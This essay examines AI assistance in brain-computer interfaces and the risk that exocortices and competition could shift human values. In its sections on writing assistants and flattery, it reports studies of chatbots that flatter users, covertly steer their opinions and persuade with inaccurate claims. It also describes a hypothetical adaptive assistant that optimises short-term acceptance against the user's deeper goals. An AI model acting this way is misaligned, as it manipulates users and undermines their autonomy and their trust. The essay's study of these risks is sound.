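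Language models that help people communicate cause problems mainly for those who want to say something unusual. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that the models can push the output towards common phrases, which is a problem for rare names, passwords, jokes, poetry and switches between languages. The models could presumably distort uncommon moral or political opinions in the same way. Khajehnejad and colleagues also think that a system becomes a co-author once it paraphrases or predicts how a sentence will continue, and He and colleagues call the resulting puzzle "who said what".

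Khajehnejad and colleagues propose keeping the neural evidence, the language model and the rule for releasing words separate, so that researchers can check how much each contributes. Users could then turn down the language model's influence, see which words the system was unsure of, and retract a sentence.

### A copilot for a cursor and a robot arm

An AI "copilot" predicts the goal of a user's movement and helps them reach it, much as a language model does for speech. Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles published the best-known test in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the four participants wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Three had no motor impairment and one was paralysed from the waist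 down.

In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table, while a camera gave the AI images of the table. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks with it and couldn't complete the task without it.

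*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that participants without impairments hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot, and the paralysed participant hit them 3.9 times as fast. His success rate with the arm was 93 per cent. These effects are large, but only one of the four people had a disability, and the tasks had a small set of obvious goals. The review lists unknown targets as a problem for future research.

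The obvious goals matter because picking one of eight targets takes only three bits of information, far less than steering a cursor along a smooth path. A copilot that handles the steering can therefore work well with a very poor brain signal. The person still makes the important choice, as long as what they want is among the goals the copilot was designed for. If someone wanted to sweep all the blocks onto the floor, a copilot designed for tidy placement might treat their commands as noise and correct them.

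### Better performance, less control

A simple way to share control is to blend two velocities:

*v* = (1 − *α*) *v*(user) + *α* *v*(copilot)

where *α* is the copilot's share. Suppose *α* is 0.8 and the user's decoded command points at right angles to the copilot's target, at the same speed. The cursor then moves within about 14 degrees of the direction the copilot prefers. If the copilot has guessed correctly, the user experiences excellent control. If it has guessed wrong, the cursor goes almost as directly to the wrong place. A test in which the experimenter sets the target, and the copilot is good at finding it, will mostly record the first case.

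Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that the usual measures of BCIs, such as accuracy, speed and ease of use, can therefore improve while the user loses control. She is most concerned about assistants that keep adapting to their user. She uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for cases where such an assistant improves a short-term measure of success and worsens something the user or their doctor cares about more:

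Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0

where *P* is the short-term measure and *G* is the lasting goal, which researchers have to specify in advance.

For example, an assistant might learn that a tired man with ALS nearly always accepts short, cheerful replies, and offer him more of them. He would communicate faster and with less effort. After a year, his daughter might have received hundreds of cheerful messages and no sign that he was frightened, although he had badly wanted to tell her. The record of accepted replies would not show a problem. If the assistant had offered cheerful replies from the start and never adapted, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance instead.

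Her remedy is to vary the assistant's pace. It would act at once when the evidence is strong and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is less sure, and ask for confirmation or hand back control when a mistake could be serious. She doesn't think slower is always better, since many of these devices need speed to be usable. The paper is conceptual and contains no new data, but it proposes a good experiment in which researchers hold the decoded brain signals constant and change only the assistance. Any difference in how far users recognised the output as their own would then be due to the assistant.

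Some evidence suggests that people notice the loss of control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, a 2020 paper, cites a finding that users preferred more control even though a highly autonomous system could do the task better. Nagarajan cites a more recent comparison in which greater automation reduced workload, but shared control better preserved users' sense of agency.

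Giving users more control also gives them more work. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to become active partners in BCIs. They consider the objection that users would constantly have to check the agent's output for plausible but made-up content, and that correcting it through a slow interface could take several rounds. They respond that agents can state how confident they are and ask when unsure. That should help with misheard words, though less with a reply that the man with ALS finds acceptable but wouldn't have written.

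### Replies drafted by a chatbot

At least two people with brain implants have used a chatbot to draft their replies. One is Mark, who has ALS and an implant made by the company Synchron. NBC San Diego carried a report that Synchron had built a chat feature with OpenAI's models, and that Mark, then 64, found it saved him time and energy when texting. According to CNET, as quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Has Been Integrated Into a Brain Implant*, the AI takes in what the other person last said and offers a menu of possible answers, and Mark selects one with a single "click". A refresh button brings up new answers if none is right.

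Synchron says that the feature can take the user's emotion into account and that the company does not share brain data with OpenAI. So for this question, the chatbot was outside Mark's head. He used the implant to click, and someone who could tap a screen could have used the same menu on a phone.

Bradford Smith, who also has ALS, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, reports that Smith used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to draft posts on X, and quotes him: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." TechRound describes another trial in which a program listened to the conversation in the room and Smith picked one of the quick replies it suggested.

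*MIT Technology Review* reported one of Smith's choices in 2025. A friend wanted a gift for a girlfriend who loved horses, and Smith chose the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which his computer spoke in a copy of his old voice. He thought the idea was creative and funny. He didn't come up with the joke, but he was pleased to have told it, and people without implants often repeat other people's jokes too. His friend, however, may not have been able to tell which parts of the conversation came from Smith.

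These accounts show that AI changed what two men said. They don't show whether it changed what either man thought, because nobody measured that.

One reason implant users might be unusually open to influence at the moment is that writing a reply without accepting suggestions takes so long. At 8 words a minute, a 20-word reply takes two and a half minutes to write, while accepting a nearly right one takes a second or two. At the 56 words a minute that one man with ALS reached by attempting to speak, the same reply takes about 21 seconds. A faster interface could therefore make users less inclined to accept suggestions.

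### Writing assistants with opinions

Experiments on people without implants are far larger, but some measure only wording. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some had an AI that suggested how to continue each sentence, which made the Indian participants' essays more like the Americans'. Someone who accepts a suggestion about pizza presumably still prefers biryani, so the essays are weak evidence of what the writers liked.

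In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side. In a survey immediately afterwards, their stated opinions had shifted the same way. Most had not noticed the assistant's bias.

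*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. They moved less when people simply read similar suggestions as a fixed text, so exposure to new arguments can't explain the whole shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

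That comparison is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether the way an AI is connected to a person matters. Much the same content had more influence when it appeared in the middle of a person's own sentence. Perhaps people take the words they accept, like the words they write themselves, as evidence of what they believe. The study measured opinions straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the difference would have lasted a week.

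### Flattery and persuasion

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2025). The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered were about a quarter more convinced they had been in the right and about a tenth less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use that chatbot again.

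The intention to apologise is closer to a person's values than a view about social media is, because it concerns how people treat those around them. But the study measured intentions, not whether people later apologised. People who have just been told they did nothing wrong may also be less inclined to apologise without caring any less about the other person.

Flattery also shifts people's views, but in different directions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' political views more extreme and more certain. A flattering assistant would therefore tend to strengthen each user's existing leanings, rather than draw users toward one position as a biased writing assistant would. Users would find this change harder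 to recognise as caused by the assistant, because they would be moving the way they already leaned.

The largest experiments concern deliberate persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the strongest models moved people's stated agreement by about ten points on a 100-point scale, 41 to 52 per cent more than a single written message from the same model did. About 40 per cent of the shift remained a month later. Conversations with many factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

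If people change their minds mostly because they have heard new factual claims, their values may well be unchanged. Someone who cares about poor families could switch from supporting a tax to opposing it after being told who would pay it. This is bad for her if the claims are false, but correcting them should lead her to support the tax again.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour as well as stated opinions. The AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting them to donate real money. People don't usually give money just to please an experimenter, but a single donation may express a concern the donor already had, and human canvassers normally rely on such concerns.

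People also act on advice they have asked for. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, studied 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. These are self-reports, and some participants were probably looking for encouragement to do what they already planned.

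None of these experiments gave people a values questionnaire before and after, and most lasted less than an hour. It's therefore an open question whether years of assistance would shift people's values as these short sessions shifted their opinions. The size of any lasting shift depends heavily on how often the influence recurs. Suppose each persuasive conversation shifts someone by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any accumulated shift survives each month. At one conversation a month, the total levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. At one a day, the same formula gives more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. That is impossible, so later conversations must persuade less than the first or their effects must fade faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

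### Would an implant make the influence stronger?

No published study seems to have compared the same assistant inside and outside the skull, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence.

An implant would probably influence people more than suggestions on a screen do. On-screen suggestions were more persuasive when they arrived while people were writing, and an implant could deliver them even earlier, before a person had put a thought into words. She would also see no boundary between the implant's contribution and her own, and users of brain-computer interfaces already tend to blame themselves for the system's errors.

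A device that reads the brain could also learn from reactions its user never expressed. Chen and colleagues describe NeuroChat, an AI tutor that estimates a learner's engagement from electrical activity at the scalp and adjusts the complexity of its teaching accordingly. This is sensible for teaching, but an assistant that used the same signal to choose arguments would detect which ones held a user's attention before the user had decided whether they agreed.

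An implant's influence would be harder to notice, but that may matter less than it seems. Most people in the writing experiments failed to notice the bias even when the suggestions were in plain sight, and warning them did not help. If noticing gave them so little protection, losing the ability to notice can't leave them much worse off. Speed seems the more serious difference, because it would take away the time Otto had to reconsider when he used his notebook.

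Today's implants add very little to the risk an ordinary chatbot already poses. Mark's and Smith's chatbots worked from text or sound and showed their suggestions on a screen, and neither sent anything into the brain. Researchers could therefore make a fair comparison by giving the same reply menu to people who select with an implant, an eye tracker or a keyboard, and asking them all about their values at the start and again a year later.

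Finding enough people is difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each. For a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, they need nearly 400 in each, about four times the number of people who have had an implanted BCI in a trial.

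## Would augmented people who kept their values be outcompeted?

Engineers might one day build an exocortex that preserved its owner's values, and a competitor might sell one that worked slightly better because it changed them. If people with the two devices then competed for jobs, money or computing power, the original values could become rare even if everyone with the first device kept them.

### Bostrom's outsourced skills

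Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes the best-known scenario of this kind. He imagines uploads, minds that run as software, in a competitive economy. Uploads could rent specialised programs for skills such as arithmetic, language or planning. These programs would usually do the work more cheaply than a mind that did everything for itself, so uploads would hand over one skill after another. Bostrom suggests that the programs might not be conscious, either singly or together, in which case the economy could become immensely productive with nobody left to enjoy it.

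He also describes a less drastic route to a similar outcome. People probably enjoy humour, music and parenting because these inclinations helped their ancestors reproduce, partly by letting them show off their talents. If uploads could inspect each other's abilities directly, showing off would no longer give them an advantage, and those who still spent time on music would earn less than those who didn't.

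Sotala and Yampolskiy call the rented programs "value-altering modules" and say their users might outcompete uploads who refused them. But some modules would alter values much more than others. One that only did arithmetic would leave its user's aims unchanged, whereas one that decided which jobs she took would apply its own criterion, like the program that shortlisted towns. She could protect her values by renting only the first kind and making the decisions herself, but that would take time that her competitors would save by letting modules decide for them.

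### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1 per cent of people adopt an augmentation that changes their values, and their group grows 5 per cent faster in each period than everyone else. If *p* is the group's share of the population after *t* periods, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/99) × 1.05^*t*

The group reaches half the population when 1.05^*t* = 99, which takes about 94 periods. With a 20 per cent advantage, it takes about 25. Most of the change comes late, and after 47 periods at 5 per cent the group's share is only about 9 per cent.

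The length of a period matters as much as the size of the advantage. 94 periods take more than two thousand years if each is a human generation of 25 years, but less than two years if each is the week a company needs to copy software and put it to work.

A group can also lose share without dying out. If the number of people who kept their values grew by 2 per cent per period, it would have increased more than sixfold by the time the other group caught up. They would be in danger only if both groups needed something in fixed supply, or if the new majority turned against them.

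The model leaves out law and social norms. A tax that cancelled the 5 per cent advantage would stop the spread, and customers might also stop it by refusing to deal with the altered group, at least while that group was small.

It also leaves out the possibility that other people could get the benefit without the change in values. Suppose everyone else adopts a safer device that gives them a 4 per cent gain. The altered group's lead then shrinks to about 1 per cent, and the group needs about 480 periods to reach half. Whether such a device is possible depends on where the advantage comes from. If a memory aid makes its users callous as a side effect, engineers can try to remove that effect and keep the better memory. But if people work harder because they no longer care about seeing their children, the change in values is the source of the advantage, and no redesign can separate the two.

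### Copied minds

Being good at a job does little to help biological people pass on their values by having children. Sotala and Valpola point out that a top lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three. A value-changing prosthesis would therefore have to spread mainly because people saw its benefits and bought one.

Uploads could copy themselves, and the best workers could afford the most copies. Sotala and Valpola consider a profession in which every employer copies the best worker. A worker 0.1 per cent better than the runner-up might then have millions of times as many copies. In the steady-growth model above, by contrast, people with an advantage that small would need about 4,600 periods to become half the population.

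The economist Robin Hanson described this kind of selection early on, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He argued that cheap copying could again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was short or hard. They would reproduce quickly, and wages would fall even as total wealth rose.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects selection to favour groups of copies whose members are willing to die for the group. Such a group could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try new training methods or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

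These groups would preserve values very well. Copies might start to disagree as their experiences diverged, so the group would replace each one with the saved original before that happened. Selection would then favour minds with stable values and little concern for their own survival. An upload who kept her ordinary human values, and so objected to being deleted, would cost more to employ. Shulman expects competition to push wages down to the cost of running a mind, and even a modest disadvantage could then leave her unable to pay for her hardware.

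He also doubts that one country could prevent this by law. If economies doubled every few weeks, as he thinks they might, a country that allowed such groups could soon dominate those that banned them. The tax that stopped the spread in the simple model would work only if all the major powers imposed it.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that he thinks Shulman treats values like a small file that could be copied into every part of a large system at almost no cost. Hanson finds it far from obvious that a mind's values could be separated from the rest of it. Copies that adapted to different tasks would probably develop different values too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. A group that kept resetting its members to one original would also lose much of what they had learned. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would secure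 most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

This is a good reply to the idea that one group of copies would take over the world. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants ordinary human values to survive, because Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for uploads who peacefully accept such contracts, and he expects the workers for a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained mind.

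All of this applies much less to a woman with an exocortex and a living brain, because no employer could copy the brain. She would become easy to copy only once her mind had moved entirely into the device.

### Merged minds

People who could not copy themselves might still gain by merging. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who joins minds with a physicist and notices a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. People who merged to pursue a shared goal could also trust each other not to leave the work to someone else.

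If these benefits were large, minds willing to lose their separate identity would have an advantage. Sotala and Valpola think such "coalescence-ready" uploads might come to dominate, until much of humanity no longer cared about remaining distinct people. They compare this to bacteria, which exchange genes freely because it helps them survive.

The wish to remain oneself is the value most clearly at risk here, but others might last. Sotala and Valpola suggest that, at the extreme, merged minds might share nearly all their memories and differ only in their core preferences. But they also warn that merging could produce preferences that neither person had. Two minds that merged to promote communism might discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, people who traded memories would probably also pick up some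 of each other's values.

### Joining AI to keep up with it

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both presented merging with AI as a way for people to avoid falling behind. When Neuralink first showed its technology in 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them go along for the ride. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day, and he thought an AI might get bored waiting for people to finish their sentences.

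In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that if people and machines both wanted to be the dominant species, they would eventually fight, so a merger was probably the best outcome for people. The merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. He sounded less worried in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), predicting that some people would probably "plug in" while many others lived much as before. When OpenAI invested in Merge Labs in January 2026, it presented brain interfaces mainly as a more natural way to use AI.

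Musk's case depends on the connection being the bottleneck. In a 2024 paper, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, even in demanding tasks such as speed typing. If so, the brain itself would soon become the bottleneck as the connection got faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly say that the biological component would slow down anyone whose brain was still partly biological.

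Some supporters of merging accept that it would not work for long. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with Hawking that people should connect their brains to computers, but expected this to help for only a couple of extra decades, until around the middle of this century. He didn't regard this as a defeat, because he saw AI as derived from human intelligence and so as the next step of the same civilisation. He thought people could shape AI to reflect human values if they could agree on what those were.

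Moravec (1992) described in *Pigs in Cyberspace* how people who tried to keep up might cease to be human. Uploads in his story have to earn their computing time in a market full of AIs. A human mind needs a simulated body and familiar-looking surroundings to stay sane, and Moravec compares such a mind to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To cut costs, an upload first gives up the simulated body, then replaces some of its inner mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, and continues until it is much like them. A few people might make a living from human-flavoured art.

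Moravec's robot surgeon fitted parts that matched the old ones, but the upload in *Pigs in Cyberspace* buys parts because they are different. The upload changes just as gradually and chooses every step, yet it does not remain human. Chalmers also expects that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely in the long run.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander argues that humans and AI will not merge by default. He says that people have never merged with their tools. A surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea, and a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. He argues that a real merger would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain still belonged to its owner.

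Alexander's last argument is an analogy with chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for human-AI hybrids to be over before anyone can build them.

The argument from tools is weaker than the one from chess. People put swords down because they need their hands for other things, but they might want to use an AI all day. The chess argument shows that a person can stop contributing to a task when the rules fix its goal. Most decisions don't have a fixed goal, so a person might still be needed to say what she wanted. But consulting her would slow things down. If firms that consulted nobody grew 5 per cent faster than firms that consulted people, they would go from 1 per cent of the economy to half in the same 94 periods.

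Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who proposed wiring distant brain areas together, thinks making people much more intelligent is worth the risk that their values might drift. He hopes they could solve problems that now seem out of reach, including how to make AI safe. His preferred method is genetic, and would give children unusually capable but otherwise ordinary human brains. This plan avoids Moravec's problem because it could succeed without people having to compete with AIs indefinitely. A few thousand brilliant people would only have to work out how to make AI safe, or persuade everyone else to wait, before AIs overtook them.

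### If machines overtake everyone

People who lost the competition would not necessarily lose everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a suggestion, based on Hanson's work, that AGIs might let people live on their accumulated wealth, as younger workers now let the retired keep theirs. They counter with the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. Unlike the horses, people own land and shares, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much cleverer beings could trick them out of nearly all their property through a series of legal trades.

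How soon this becomes the main problem depends on the speed of AI progress. In late 2026, leading AI systems are improving noticeably every few months, while implants still have far fewer connections than an exocortex would need. If the number of connections kept growing at its past rate, implants would still have too few about twenty years after the date when Kurzweil expected hybrids to fall behind. AI might speed up the engineering, but not necessarily the brain's own slow learning. Fast AI progress therefore most weakens the case for merging as a way to keep up. It also weakens the case for Benson-Tilsen's plan, because the children would need about two decades to grow up. Kurzweil made the same objection to genetic engineering in 2001.

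Hanson's and Shulman's predictions depend more on which technology arrives first, since they assume that uploads come before human-level AI or can at least compete with it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. If that is right, AGI will probably come first. They also give the opposite analogy, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

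Competition among augmented people would matter most if AI progress stalled or governments held it back, because a small advantage would then have decades to spread. If AI continues to improve quickly, people who refuse a value-changing prosthesis may fall behind AI at about the same time as rivals who accept one, so they would lose very little by keeping their values.

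## When is a change of values a loss, and what could prevent it?

Few people would want a brain device that froze their values. According to Gallup, 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71 per cent did in 2022. Some of the increase came from younger people replacing older ones, but many individuals also changed their minds. If a device had frozen everyone's values in 1996, those who changed their minds would still hold views that most of them now presumably regard as mistaken.

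However, their approval of the change is weak evidence that it was an improvement. After taking enough of the pills, Gandhi would consider his former pacifism a mistake. We therefore need tests to tell growth from loss that don't depend only on the later self's approval.

### Telling growth from loss

Whether a change of values is a loss depends partly on whether the person had reasons for it. A woman who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse can say what changed her mind, and she might start again if she learned that the visit had misled her. If an implant made meat taste of metal, no new fact would persuade her to eat it again. The reasons must have produced the change, since a clever person can invent good ones afterwards. But people also fall in love or develop a taste for Johnny Cash without reasons, and they are usually no worse off.

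Another test is whether the earlier self would have endorsed the process, whatever she thought of the result. The philosopher John Christman defended a similar test in 1991. On his account, a desire is someone's own if she did not resist the way it developed, and would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. A young conservative can accept that university may change her politics through argument, even if she hopes it won't. She would probably refuse a pill with the same effect. The weakness of this test is that narrow-minded people reject some good processes. A racist might object to working alongside the people he despises, although it could do him a lot of good.

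A change of values is less worrying if the person could still reverse it later. To do so, she must be able to remove the device and also take her old concerns seriously enough to reconsider them. But many good changes are irreversible. Parents can't undo how much they came to care about their children, and few of them see that as a loss.

Finally, someone else may gain from the change. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, warn that a company selling an AI adviser could program it to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Such a motive is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the change is a loss, since good teachers are paid too. An exocortex that represented some considerations badly could also distort its owner's values without benefiting anyone.

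The questions about reasons and process bear most directly on whether a change was a loss. Whether the change can be reversed affects how much harm a mistake would do, and whether someone profits from the change affects how likely a mistake is.

### Self-creation, posthumans and vampires

Philosophers disagree about whether a person has a true self that an enhancement could betray. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, John Danaher relays Erik Parens's explanation that critics and defenders of enhancement both appeal to authenticity but mean different things by it. Critics are grateful for certain fixed traits and regard them as essential to who they are, while defenders admire people's ability to create themselves.

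The philosopher David DeGrazia defends self-creation. In a 2000 article, he imagined a woman who isn't ill but wants to take Prozac to become more confident and outgoing. If she has thought it through and identifies with the change, he thinks her new personality is as authentic as her old one. In a later paper, he argues that a sound understanding of identity largely answers the charge that enhancement is inauthentic. He considers several traits that critics have treated as too central to a person to be altered, and he rejects that view for each of them.

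This view permits a great deal of change, as long as the person chooses it autonomously. But an exocortex owner might drift into values she never chose, and identify with them only because the device had changed her. Huang (2015) objects that authenticity can't be a matter of identity or subjective preference alone, and that DeGrazia neglects rationality and the capacity for self-correction. The owner would need both capacities to notice the drift and respond to it.

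Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) is the best-known case against radical enhancement, which he defines as improving important abilities far beyond what humans can now do. He argues that some values are relative to a species, so experiences that are rightly precious to a human may be worth nothing to a posthuman. For example, someone who could absorb a symphony in a second might have no reason to sit through a concert with her husband. Agar accepts more moderate enhancement, and his argument doesn't depend on the technology failing.

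In his 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom replied to such worries by arguing that some posthuman lives could be extremely worthwhile, and that it could be good for people like us to live them. An adult who no longer enjoys a sandpit has usually found better things to do. Bostrom also lists conditions that would help someone remain the same person through such a change. The changes would be gradual, she would freely choose each one, and her new capacities would add to her old ones without replacing them. She would also keep her memories, her relationships and many of her basic desires. Bostrom lists keeping one's desires separately from changing gradually, so he doesn't assume that gradual change alone would be enough.

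In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's doubt that anyone could choose to become nonhuman, because a life with different virtues would have no meaning within that person's current life. Following Richard Volkman, he answers that the wish to exceed our limits is part of human nature, so a human can have human reasons for the choice. That may be true, but people can regret choices they made for natural and sincere reasons.

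L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such decisions are hard even for someone who thinks carefully. Paul imagines a person who could become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say they love it, but she can't know what it is like until she tries, and their enthusiasm may come from having become vampires. Paul also discusses a real case, cochlear implants for deaf children. People usually choose by weighing each outcome by how good and how likely it is. This method fails here because the person can't tell how good the outcome would be, and because the choice will change the preferences she would use to judge it. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. This may work for someone who is curious, but it doesn't protect her current values.

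In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes counting the preferences of both selves. Suppose a woman rates her present life 10 and would go on doing so if she refused an implant. She rates life with the implant 2, but would rate it 12 once she had it. If her present preferences have weight *w* and her later ones have weight 1 − *w*, the score for accepting is

2*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 10*w*

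This exceeds 10 whenever *w* is below 0.2, so if most of the weight goes to the many years after surgery, she should accept. But a device that only made its owner very easy to satisfy could also score 12. The method needs a way to discount approval that the device itself produced, and the tests of reasons and process could help.

### What relatives regard as losing someone

Families of people with brain diseases have seen real changes of this kind. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients, mostly spouses, recruited through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), which often reduces empathy and social restraint; Alzheimer's disease (114), which mainly damages memory; or ALS (58), which mainly affects movement.

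The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as humour and creativity. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for being "the same person underneath" was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three groups had about equal difficulty with daily life, so differences in general disability can't explain the differences in these ratings.

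Strohminger and Nichols then estimated each symptom's separate contribution to loss of identity. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor. If the other symptoms were the same, a patient whose moral change was one standard deviation larger tended to score 0.73 standard deviations higher on loss of identity. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss, depression and changes in the nonmoral traits had no measurable effect.

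The result for memory is less certain than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, for whom the survey measured memory in more detail, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients, a moderate effect remains possible. The same relative also gave both sets of ratings, so someone who felt bitter about the illness might have rated the patient worse on everything.

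The study also concerns diseases that mostly change people for the worse. In a 2015 experiment by Kevin Tobia, participants were more likely to say that a man was no longer the same person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. Relatives' sense of losing someone therefore seems to include a judgement that the change was bad. Their reports are useful for detecting harm, but they are not a neutral measure of how much someone's values have changed.

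### A nurse who changed her mind

Suppose a hospice nurse gets an exocortex at 45 because she wants to study medicine. Before surgery, she writes a letter asking her doctors to remove the device if she ever stops caring about sitting with dying patients, unless someone has argued her out of it. Six years later she manages the budget for a group of hospitals. She hasn't sat with a patient for years and thinks it would waste her time, because her vaccination programme saves about 40 lives a year. When the doctors show her the letter, she is touched, but she says she wrote it without considering how many lives she could save, and she wants to keep the device.

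She has reasons, and many people without implants would find them persuasive. But suppose her diaries show that she lost interest in her patients in the second year, long before she looked at any vaccination figures. Then the argument probably didn't cause the change, though it may be sound.

In her letter, she accepted being changed by argument. Suppose engineers find that the device represents statistics very well but faces rather poorly. She would hardly have endorsed being changed that way, so the change fails this test more clearly than the test of reasons.

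She agrees to switch the device off for six weeks. By the fourth week, she is again moved by a patient's fear. Once the device is back on, she remembers that feeling as a kind of fatigue. The change in her values is reversible for now, but it may not be in ten years if more of her mind has moved into the device.

It's hard to conclude much from who benefits here. The manufacturer earns a monthly fee and the hospitals get an unusually productive manager, but the vaccinated children gain too, and the manager's earlier self would have been glad about that.

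The tests give the nurse's doctors good reason for concern, but not for removing the device against her will. In *Human Identity and Bioethics*, DeGrazia asks what authority earlier plans have over someone who no longer remembers making them or cares about them. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should follow the earlier wishes of a person with dementia even if she now seems content, because those wishes express her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should act on the patient's present interests. The nurse has a stronger claim to have her present wishes followed than Dworkin's patient does, because she still has a view of her life as a whole and can defend it.

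The doctors could reasonably leave the device in place, add nothing to it, and ask the engineers to correct how it handles faces. If she still preferred vaccination programmes a year later, her new values would look much more like growth.

### Checks that a changed person might refuse

The doctors could ask these questions only because they had her letter and diaries. A proper baseline would also include questionnaires, real decisions with the reasons for them, and ratings by people who knew her well. It would need many measurements, because single scores are noisy. Suppose nobody's values change, and answers given a week apart correlate at 0.7. The error is then √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.55 standard deviations, for one score and about 0.77 for the difference between two. A change would have to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations before noise became an unlikely explanation. If she answered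 ten times before surgery and ten times afterwards, and the errors were independent, the threshold for a change in her average score would fall to about 0.5.

A baseline can still mislead. Someone who is depressed before surgery may record values that reflect her depression. People also change how they use words, which quality-of-life researchers call response shift. The nurse might rate compassion as highly as before but now use the word to mean something she can express in a budget.

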